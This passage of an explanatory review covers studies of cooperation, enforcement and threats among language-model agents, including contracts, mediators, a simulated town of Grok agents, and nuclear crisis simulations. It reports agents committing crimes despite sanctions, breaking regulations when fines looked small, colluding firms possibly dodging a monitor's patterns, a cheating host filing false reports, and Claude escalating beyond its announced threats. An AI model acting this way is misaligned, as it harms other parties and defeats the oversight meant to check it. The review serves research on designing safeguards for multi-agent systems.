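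The ranking also reversed in a stag hunt, where players can cooperate without any threat. The better equilibrium has a payoff of 5. The average payoff was about 4.9 with both versions of reputation, 4.8 with repetition, 4.7 with mediators, 4.3 with contracts and 3.7 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially poorly with contracts, perhaps because contracts complicated a simple game. Agents that need only reassurance may therefore do better with reputation or repetition than with a contract.

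### Why did reputation do so badly?

In the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Models also did slightly worse with the fuller histories that the theory requires, possibly because they handled long records badly.

The models do not seem to have used the records to reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Many defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so records of defection appeared early. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents could undermine cooperation across the whole group in this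 way.

Reputation can work much better when agents explain what happened. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, tested eight models in a game where an agent can give something up so that another agent gains more. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. Without communication, six of the models never cooperated. When recipients could post public comments about donors, ranging from praise to harsh criticism, cooperation rose to between 60% and 100%, depending on the model.

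When a bare 1 or 0 replaced the comments, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had agreed on what the numbers meant. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with comments. A record of actions may therefore need a shared interpretation. The study also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.8, which gave its agents more reason to protect their reputations. When the agents knew that the game would end, the reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip.

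Zhu and colleagues also tested their system against two attackers that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience.

Results for repetition depend heavily on the prompt and the model. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a resource. When told to maximize their profit in the current round, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximize their profit over ten rounds and informed that lower bids would save everyone money, they reached the best joint outcome. The second prompt nearly gave them the strategy, so the result doesn't show that they would have found it on their own. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) found that GPT-4o often cooperated less in the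 final round of a repeated game than in a game played once. The 59% for repetition in *CoopEval* is therefore no more general than the figures for other mechanisms.

### A market with eighteen traders

A larger experiment produced a different ranking. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, for 200 rounds. Each agent produced one of three goods. It lost 1 unit of utility for each unit it produced and gained 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. An agent that produced two units and traded them for one unit of each of the other goods earned 6 − 2 = 4. But an agent could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing.

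The agents could always send messages. The researchers added one mechanism at a time and introduced traders that always cheated. There were 4 of these traders after round 50, 8 after round 100 and 16 after round 150. The table shows the honest agents' average utility, summed over the rounds.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
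| Agents can change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for non-delivery | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

If both sides delegated a trade, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither side could cheat. The agents used this free service for 58% of trades. With sanctions, an agent could give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another. In the court, a victim gave up 1 unit to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against a public ledger. A guilty trader lost 5 units and the victim received 3, while anyone who filed a false complaint was fined 2.

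Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it. They think sanctions failed because each agent left the expense of punishing to others, and the court failed because the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged victims from using it.

These explanations are incomplete. If agents had ignored the sanctions or the court, the market should have done about as well as it did with messages alone. But it did much worse, even in the first 50 rounds, before the cheats arrived. The punishments may have destroyed value, or the threat of them may have discouraged trade.

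The contracts ranked below messages alone, although they did best in *CoopEval*. The agents drew up 4,817 contracts, of which 3,330 reached the delivery date, and they broke 21% of those. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared to 12,563 with messages alone. Ng and Shen blame the number of steps, because every trade needed a new proposal, a review and two signatures, and agents that would have delivered anyway gained little from these steps. In *CoopEval*, the software took the players through signing a single contract for the whole game.

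The penalty may also have been too small for large orders. It was fixed at 6, while each unit of a good that an agent needed was worth 3. A trader that withheld three units and exchanged them elsewhere could gain up to 9, more than the penalty.

The researchers ran each mechanism only once and with only one model, so small differences in the table mean little, but those between the mediator and the two punishment mechanisms are large enough to take more seriously. In a second phase, they had language models try to undermine the mediated market. The most damaging attack lowered the honest agents' utility by 13%, to 1,350, which was still above the total for messages alone against simple cheats. Another attempt raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen think those attackers accidentally made trading easier, but results could also vary this much from run to run.

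### Why do equally capable mechanisms perform so differently?

Under a signed contract, an agent needs to reason little about others, because cooperating is its best choice whatever they do. With repetition, it has to foresee that its partner will respond to today's action and that the effects of this response will outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. With reputation, it has to predict how strangers will interpret its record, which depends on how they expect others to interpret theirs.

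Designing a good contract or mediator is the difficult step, but only one agent has to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. A capable model could therefore handle the design for weaker ones, which only had to recognise a good proposal. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, which is why mediators did worse than contracts in mixed populations. In the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator can make delegating best whatever the others do, so players also have to expect others to delegate.

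The mechanisms also differ in who has to punish. Under a contract, payment is automatic, and a mediator defects on behalf of a player whose partner did not delegate. With repetition, the victim punishes, while reputation relies on strangers who have lost nothing. If the rest cooperate with everyone, at least five eighths of agents must act on bad records to deter a cheat in this prisoner's dilemma, and each agent that does so risks getting a bad record itself.

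Every mechanism has several equilibria, but trying to reach the good one is riskier under some mechanisms than others. Suppose an agent thinks its partner either uses a grim trigger strategy or always defects. If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts five rounds on average.

| Agent's strategy | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
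| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

The agent should start by cooperating only if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its partner uses grim trigger. But offering to sign the contract described above loses nothing if the other side refuses, and delegating to the good mediator gives the same payoff as defecting if the other side defects. An agent can therefore try either without trusting its partner. This may be the main practical advantage of contracts and mediators among agents that have never met.

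### Contracts need an enforcer and a clear form

In all these experiments, the simulation enforced the contract or ran the mediator. On a real platform, the agents have to trust whoever holds the money or carries out the actions. The next section covers dishonest hosts.

Enforcement also takes resources, and *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons largely left out these costs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player gains 1 from mediation, so neither would pay a fee of more than 1. Even a small fee for delegating would mean that an agent could no longer safely delegate without trusting its partner, because it would lose the fee whenever the partner defected. A mediator could avoid this by charging only when both players delegate.

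The form of a contract can matter as much as its terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent lacked the other's colour, so it often needed the other to use chips on its behalf. Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises to help in this way, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

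Some pairs negotiated contracts that were converted into code, which transferred the promised chips automatically. This raised their joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Others kept the agreement as a conversation, which a separate language model interpreted at each step. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with code, 61% with no contract and 46% with the conversation. The agreements kept as conversations covered about as many squares as the code did, but agents relied on them too much and turned down further trades they still needed.

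Contracts in this game mainly helped the weaker side. When only one agent needed help, code contracts raised its score by 68% but did not significantly change the other agent's. Agents that bargain harder may refuse to sign unless they get a larger share. Wyse and colleagues tested only pairs of the same model, so they could not test how a strong negotiator would treat a weak one.

A contract also depends on someone noticing when a player breaks it. The software in *CoopEval* detected every action. If an enforcer notices only 40% of defections, the payment in the prisoner's dilemma has to exceed 2.5 instead of 1. A mediator that carries out the actions itself avoids this problem, but agents can delegate only actions the mediator can perform. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that most studies of such institutions use small matrix games or markets. A shared codebase offers many more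 ways to do harm, and an attacker can look for one the contract does not cover.

### Attackers that never sign

A mediator can protect a trader from a stranger that refuses to use the mediator, because a trade requires both sides to agree. If the mediator cancels any trade that only one side has delegated to it, the stranger gets nothing. But an agent can delete another agent's files without the victim's consent. A contract among the other agents cannot penalize an attacker that hasn't signed it, and a mediator that acts only for agents that delegate to it cannot stop an attacker that doesn't.

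Agents that rely on contracts therefore still need narrow permissions, or a way to punish outsiders who haven't signed. A platform can reduce the problem by admitting only agents whose operators have signed a contract and paid a deposit. An attacker's operator then risks losing the deposit, unless the attacker broke in without signing anything.

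## Does punishment deter language-model agents?

Agents can try to block or punish an attacker that has signed no contract. *Guardrails Between Agents* compares the two approaches in a simulated town of ten agents. David Hyland-Wood, Peter Robinson and Rob Ewin published it in November 2026, after four studies totalling 79 runs. They pre-registered each study, recording their hypotheses and methods before the main runs began.

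### A town with four crimes

The town imitates one from *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for running groups of agents over long periods. Nothing enforced the rules in the original, and a town of ten agents running xAI's model Grok lost all of them within four days. Hyland-Wood's team did not have the original program, so they rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs. They used only Grok agents because they wanted the hardest case.

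Each agent takes one turn per game hour and chooses from 39 tools for talking, working, voting and so on. Four of the tools are crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning down buildings. In most runs, an agent that punched or intimidated another gained 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay for work.

The researchers compared four main conditions:

- With no enforcement, crimes have no consequences.
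- With witness reports, a victim or witness can report a crime. The software upholds an accurate report with the probability that police in New South Wales take legal action over that kind of crime, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 21.1% for theft. It then penalises the offender at once.
- With a signed record, every action carries a digital signature. The software looks up the reported crime in the record, so it can prove every accurate report.
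- With refusal, the software checks each action before it takes effect and rejects all four crimes.

Refusal is prevention in the sense used earlier, and the two kinds of reporting are deterrence by punishment. All three researchers helped design the system that signs and checks the actions, so they had an interest in its success. They published their code and data and reported every run, including those that stopped early.

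### Refusal stopped every crime

No agent committed a crime in any of the first eight runs with refusal, because the software is designed to reject every crime. It rejected 124 attempts, 109 of them by a single agent called Anchor. Signing actions without checking them made no clear difference. Those runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in the unsigned town.

Refusal has limits that these totals don't show. In one of the runs that allowed a small number of each crime, the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching, so the rules have to cover every harmful action, not only the most common one. The researchers could also remove four tools with little loss because they had chosen tools that were crimes by definition. A tool for deleting files also has honest uses, and the study did not measure what honest agents lose without such a tool.

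### Punishment had mixed results

At first, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. The researchers then let them report from anywhere. The table shows totals across five runs per condition. Each run lasted three game days under the first rule and two under the second.

| Condition | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine | Crimes per day | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
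| **Reports at the station only** | | | | | | |
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 12.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness reports | 267 | 249 | 18 | 17.8 | 43 | 17 |
| Signed record | 260 | 251 | 9 | 17.3 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reports from anywhere** | | | | | | |
| Witness reports | 154 | 126 | 28 | 15.4 | 50 | 21 |
| Signed record | 118 | 107 | 11 | 11.8 | 39 | 36 |

When agents had to walk to the station to report a crime, they rarely did, and the towns with punishment had more crime than the town without it. Once agents could report from anywhere, they filed about one report for every three crimes. The software proved 92% of reports using the signed record and 42% using witnesses. The towns with the record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 in the towns without it, and had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs.

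The researchers did not rerun the town without enforcement under the new reporting rule, so this comparison is only between two kinds of punishment. In the earlier runs, the town without enforcement had 12.7 crimes per day, slightly more than the 11.8 with the record and easy reporting. Punishment may therefore have reduced overall crime very little, even with certain proof.

The nine agents other than Anchor give some evidence of deterrence. They committed 2.6 crimes per day without enforcement, 2.8 with witnesses and easy reporting, and 1.1 with the record. However, the prompts may have caused this difference, because agents in the town with the record read that "a reported crime is always proven", while the others read only that it might be. When agents could report only at the station, the nine committed 39 crimes without enforcement and 9 with the record. Agents filed only 11 reports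 in five runs with the record, so the nine had very little experience of punishment, and the warning probably deterred them more than the penalties did.

### Why crime still paid

The researchers did a rough calculation for intimidation, the most common crime. An offender gained 80 Influence and lost 210 if someone reported the crime and the software upheld the report. With a report rate of 0.33, the expected penalty was

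0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 with the signed record, and

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 with witnesses.

Both figures are below 80, so by Becker's condition an agent that cared only about Influence should have kept offending. The record reduced the agent's average profit per crime from 46 to 11.

With the record, intimidation would become unprofitable if agents reported more than 38% of cases (80/210). With witnesses, they would have to report more than 78%. If the report rate stayed at 33%, the penalty would have to exceed about 242 with the record and 499 with witnesses. The town with the record came quite close to making crime unprofitable but never did, so the study can't show whether Grok agents would stop if crime were unprofitable.

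### The agent that did not respond

Poor incentives are only part of the explanation, because one agent, Anchor, seemed not to respond to incentives at all. It committed 86% of the crimes when agents could report from anywhere, and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile contains instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations".

Agents reoffended after 49 of the 57 sanctions, and seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run. The median time to reoffend was one game hour, which is a single turn. Anchor committed a crime about every two hours on average, so there is no sign that it paused after being punished.

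In another set of runs, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, so that crime no longer led to better pay. Crime should have fallen if Anchor had been offending for the pay, but it fell in three pairs of runs and rose in the other three. In its stated reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict that its profile called for. Such an agent has little reason to value what a fine takes away, so even a much larger fine might not stop it.

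A better experiment would raise the expected penalty well above 80 and run the town both with and without the instruction to create conflict. If crime stopped only in the runs without the instruction, the agent's goal would be the main obstacle to deterrence. If it stopped in both, the original penalty was too small.

The agents committed 36 fewer crimes in total with the record, a decrease that Hyland-Wood and his co-authors attribute to the nine agents other than Anchor. But Anchor accounted for more than half of it, with its crimes falling from 126 to 107. Crimes by the other nine fell by 61%, compared with 15% for Anchor. Anchor's decrease may be due to chance, because runs with identical rules varied a lot, from 5 crimes to 43 with the record.

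### When do models respond to penalties?

Other experiments suggest that models can respond strongly to penalties, sometimes in the wrong direction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant, with instructions to keep costs down. A regulation required the company to buy from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

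Some prompts added a $2,400 fine and described an audit as unlikely. This fine cannot deter a buyer that only compares costs, because even certain punishment would just cancel out the saving. Other prompts described an audit as likely and added a $7,200 fine, which deters such a buyer if the chance of punishment is above one third.

When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Adding the small fine reduced compliance to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4. With the large fine, Gemini again complied every time. GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied, with or without the small fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop under the small fine to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A weak penalty can deter less than no penalty if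 it leads an agent to treat the penalty as the price of breaking the rule.

Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed and described the small fine, but 92% of the time when it also said that another company had been fined. The agents in the town ran a later Grok model, but this result makes it less likely that Grok models in general ignore punishment, so Anchor's profile is a more plausible explanation. Penalties can also lose their effect under pressure. With the same mild wording and small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline.

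These agents only read about penalties, but *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) imposed them in a simulated market. Two firms chose how much of two products to make, and could collude by each taking over one product. Software checked the public market data every round. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm.

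Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, in 44% when the prompt prohibited it, and in 5.6% with the penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, and collusion decreased in all six combinations of models, including a pair of Grok-4 Fast agents. Unlike in the town, the agents were trying to maximise profit, which the fines took away, and the software detected collusion without waiting for a victim to report it. These two differences probably explain much of the penalties' success.

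The deterrent was still far from perfect, as the software warned or penalised a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. The software also looked for some of the same patterns used to measure collusion, so firms may have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in other ways. Part of the effect could also come from the notice that firms received every round, which included advice on how to return to good standing. The simple prohibition did not include this advice.

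In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of punishment. They gave a model thousands of personal profiles and asked whether each person would steal a luxury handbag, hit someone with a bottle or accept money for sex. Crime was common when the prompt said there would be no consequences. It fell as the stated punishment became harsher, and disappeared from the third of five levels onward. For theft, the third level was one to two years in prison.

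This is weak evidence about how an agent responds to its own punishment, because the model was predicting what a person would do and faced no consequences itself. Real people do steal despite the risk of prison, so a rate of zero suggests the model exaggerates deterrence. A second simulation, in which a company could exploit its three workers, is more relevant. Whenever a new law penalised one form of exploitation, the company looked for another that was still legal, much as the agents in the town moved from intimidation to punching.

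### Who will report and who will punish?

An attack that nobody reports goes unpunished, however good the evidence. In the town, reporting was also dangerous. When reports had to go through the police station, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, compared with 32 when agents could report from anywhere. Some of these may have been ordinary attacks rather than retaliation, because Anchor attacked often and the study did not compare reporters with similar agents that had stayed silent. But a victim that expects retaliation has a good reason not to report, and the report rate was already too low to make crime unprofitable. Refusal avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports.

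Reporting can also take time and money. In one version of the company simulation by Wang and colleagues, workers had to pay $200 to sue and missed work while they did so. Their average welfare, on a scale that combined cash, wages, hours and safety, was 69.6, compared with 74.7 when suing was free.

Punishment in the town was automatic once the software had proven a report, but in many groups the members have to punish one another and use their own resources to do it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Members of each group decided how many tokens to put into a shared pot. In one group, they could also spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

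Llama 3.3 chose the group with sanctions 99.6% of the time and contributed nearly everything it had. The reasoning model o1-mini chose it only 28% of the time, and contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. One of its explanations was that it could take advantage of others where nobody could punish it. Sanctions can't deter agents that are free to leave, and agents that intend to exploit others have the most reason to leave. Reasoning doesn't always lead models to avoid sanctions, since o3-mini chose the group with sanctions every time at its medium reasoning setting.

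Even in that group, the models rarely punished. People in an earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while the highest figure for any model was 0.88, and DeepSeek-V3 punished only once for every 20 rewards. In *Outraged AI* (2025), by contrast, models including DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did, and most of the models were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. A model that hardly ever punishes in one setting may punish readily in another, so developers should test how readily a model punishes in the setting where they plan to use it.

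More punishment is not always better. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied models that are now several generations old. Twelve agents took turns donating resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each game, new agents replaced the less successful half and could learn from the survivors' strategies. In one version, a donor could also spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's.

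The option to punish left groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents somewhat richer on average, made groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents much poorer and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, and every punishment destroyed resources on both sides. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, or about four times in roughly 7,000 encounters. Punishment would be this rare if the threat alone were enough to deter. But Claude's results varied widely between runs, and there were only five runs with punishment and five without, so the improvement may have had another cause.

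### What if the judge is dishonest?

The system that judged offences was honest in all these experiments except some versions of the company simulation. The last study in *Guardrails Between Agents* dropped this assumption. The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations, and one organisation, whose agents included Anchor, hosted the town. Its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. When the host was honest, there were no crimes in five runs.

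The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence from its log. Every four hours, it also filed a false report against a random agent from another organisation. Over five runs, the host let through 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 false reports, each of which got an innocent agent punished.

In the alternative system, every organisation checked the record for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused's found the crime in the record. The same attempts to cheat led to no crimes and no false convictions.

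The researchers expected these results from the design and listed them as checks that the experiment was working. The results show that the software worked as intended, but not how it would withstand other attacks. For example, since every other organisation had to agree, a dishonest one could have blocked honest actions or denied finding evidence against an ally. The programmed cheats included neither tactic, and the agents had no tools for attacking the record system itself.

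The other two organisations' agents kept reporting after their complaints failed, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They tried to attack the host's agents about as often as under an honest host. The researchers had expected these victims either to stop reporting or to strike back. None of the victims proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. One reason may be that their prompts still contained the line "a reported crime is proven from the record", although this was no longer true.

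The workers in *Law in Silico*, by contrast, sued less when a corrupt system overturned 70% of the decisions in their favour. They filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company's lawsuits against them rose from 0.8 to 4.3. These agents ran a DeepSeek model and their goal was their own welfare, so the passivity of the Grok agents may not be typical. But operators whose agents use someone else's platform should not count on the agents to notice that the platform is cheating them.

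### Is the operator a better target?

Anchor attacked others because of its written profile, which its operator could have changed at any time. Fifty-four sanctions did not change Anchor's behaviour, but an operator that had to pay for each one would have had a reason to rewrite the profile. Companies care about money, and they can respond to a penalty by changing their agents' goals. In the study of the dishonest host, an operator was also behind the cheating, and no penalty on its agents would have addressed that.

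However, fining the operator gives it no financial reason to intervene if it still expects to profit from each crime, for example by gaining the equivalent of 80 and paying 69. Someone also has to trace the agent to its operator before imposing a fine.

Operators also decide what their agents know about a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues recommend stating rules as commands and leaving fines out of the prompt for models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which may otherwise treat them as a cost of doing business. An operator that wanted to break a rule could instead tell its agent, truthfully, that audits are unlikely and fines are small, and let the agent decide to break the rule without ordering it to. A law that punishes operators only for what they order would not cover this. The agent's written reasoning could serve as evidence, since the models mentioned the regulation in 96% of the 6,743 violations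 that Okamoto and colleagues classified.

Suspension works even if neither the agent nor its operator responds to fines. In the town, Anchor received a sanction about once every nine hours. If each sanction had also suspended it for nine hours, it would have been unable to attack anyone roughly half the time, assuming that others kept reporting it at the same rate while it was active. Suspension would only temporarily prevent attacks by an agent like Anchor, but it would also punish an agent that values its work. It does more harm than a fine when a report is false, and an operator can get around it by starting a copy of the agent under another name, unless the suspension covers all the operator's agents.

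## Can commitments and threats start the conflicts they are meant to prevent?

The defender in the attack game prevented an attack by committing to retaliate, and the attacker could not commit to anything itself. When both sides can commit, each may do so before it learns what the other has done. These commitments can then force them into a conflict that neither wanted.

### Two drivers without steering wheels

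Game theorists study this danger with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Clifton gives these payoffs, with driver A's first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to drive on if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other drives on. The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each drives on 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games.

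If A visibly throws out its steering wheel, B can only choose between −1 and −10, so B swerves and A gets 1. But B can do the same, and if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash and get −10 each.

Committing earlier doesn't help. Suppose the drivers decide the night before whether to remove their steering wheels. If only one does, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they get −10 each. If neither does, and both then swerve, they get 0 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the drivers are still playing chicken when they decide whether to commit.

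The fear that the other agent will commit first makes this worse. Let q be the chance that B has already committed without A knowing. Committing is then worth (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q to A. If both agents would swerve unless B had already committed, waiting would be worth −q to A, and A would commit only if q were below 10%. If A instead expects B to commit as soon as A hesitates, waiting is worth −1, and A commits if q is below about 18%.

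Monitoring can make such clashes more or less likely. Clifton points out that a country that watches another closely will probably notice if it is building a doomsday device, and so avoid making its own commitment at the same time. But agents also have less reason to commit if nobody can see them do it, so monitoring can encourage commitments too. The most dangerous case may be when agents can see each other's commitments, but only after a delay.

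### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pressure to commit before others do could lead advanced AI systems into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to yield without retaliating. It also yields to credible threats, unless it has a strong enough reason to protect its reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do.

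Whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the others before it commits, not on clock time. Once an agent knows that its counterpart has committed to a demand, it has a reason to adapt to that demand, so it may do better by committing before it finds out. All the agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

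In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives. Suppose A and B must divide ten hours of computing time, of which B can use at most five, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their payoffs, which gives them five hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 6.67 hours and B gets 3.33. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to 11.67 hours, and each is bound to punish the other as a bully.

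One objection is that a capable AI would foresee such conflicts and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead it to commit before it has thought enough. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that software can bind itself much more easily, by changing its own code, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. People are partly protected because they can't make such commitments. For example, as a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she could have bound herself to do it.

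An agent can also resist unfair demands without committing first. Suppose A and B are dividing $10 and B thinks $5 each is fair. If A demands $6, B can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it commits. B still accepts most $6 demands, so the deal fails only about one time in six.

This works only if A takes B's policy into account. A may have committed to its demand earlier, when it expected B to yield. A and B may also disagree about what is fair. If each thinks it deserves $6, B accepts A's demand with a probability just below 4/6, and the deal fails about a third of the time, which is wasteful but much better than all-out conflict.

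*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted online in April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid being influenced by its counterpart if it made its own commitment before simulating the counterpart. Within days, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" and retreated to the narrower claim that a small overlap between two commitments need not escalate into disaster. A mandatory waiting period before commitments become binding might also help, because agents could see a clash coming and withdraw, though each would want the other to withdraw instead.

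People still disagree about whether agents able to make such commitments would also be wise enough to avoid the race. Kokotajlo is "not certain that this is a big problem", and the example of the two AI systems is a thought experiment.

### Extortion uses the same tools

Whatever makes a deterrent threat credible can also help an extortionist. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose leaving would cost Bob $300 and gain Alice $200, and the advertisements would do $500 of damage to his business.

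If Bob refuses, Alice would lose $100 by running the advertisements and gain nothing, so her threat is empty. But suppose that, like the defender in the attack game, she hands the decision to a program that nobody can stop. Bob then loses $500 if he stays and $300 if he leaves, so he leaves.

The defender leaves the other side alone unless it attacks, whereas Alice harms Bob unless he gives something up. But this distinction depends on what each side is entitled to. If Bob had promised to stay out of the market, Alice could call the advertisements a punishment for breaking his word.

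A platform that bans certain commitment devices to prevent extortion therefore also weakens deterrence. It could instead refuse to enforce certain commitments. The law typically does not let people ask to be locked up if they fail to carry out a threat, as Clifton notes, but a smart contract does not screen out such commitments.

### Refusing to give in

If Alice knows that Bob never gives in to threats, she expects to lose $100 by threatening him, so she doesn't. Bob can deter her even if he sometimes gives in. If he gives in with probability g, Alice's expected gain from a threat is 200g − 100(1 − g) dollars, which is negative when g is below one third.

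However, Bob has to adopt this policy, and Alice has to learn of it, before she commits. The table shows Bob's payoff first.

| | Alice commits to her threat | Alice makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob commits to refusing** | −500, −100 | 0, 0 |
| **Bob stays flexible** | −300, 200 | 0, 0 |

As in chicken, both do worst when both commit. If Alice has already bound herself, Bob loses $200 more by refusing than by leaving. He might still refuse in order to discourage other extortionists, but only if they will hear about it.

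Alice may also not believe Bob. If she thinks there is more than a one-third chance that he is bluffing, her threat is still worth making.

An agent that ignores every threat can't be deterred from attacking others. If the attacker in the attack game commits to ignoring threats of retaliation, and the defender commits to retaliating, the attack goes ahead and both get −1. A sensible policy would resist extortion but still respect deterrence. However, the two agents may disagree about which threats are extortion, because an aggressor has an incentive to describe its victim's warning that way.

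Language models have trouble with a simpler distinction, between threats that would cause harm and threats that would harm nobody. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models tended never to give in to threats, while others often gave in to harmless threats as readily as to harmful ones.

### Threats between models in a nuclear crisis

In Payne's simulated crises between nuclear powers, threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions Payne examined, which ranged from announcements to strikes. They de-escalated after 18% of actions at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike. The few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

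In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced their attacks.

Credibility did not reliably bring peace either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but their game lasted all 40 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so the difference could be due to chance. It may also reflect what each model was credible about, since GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint in games without a deadline.

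Claude's announcements also became less reliable as conflicts escalated. Its actions matched them 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. An opponent can't avoid a conflict by complying with a threat if the threat understates what the agent making it will do.

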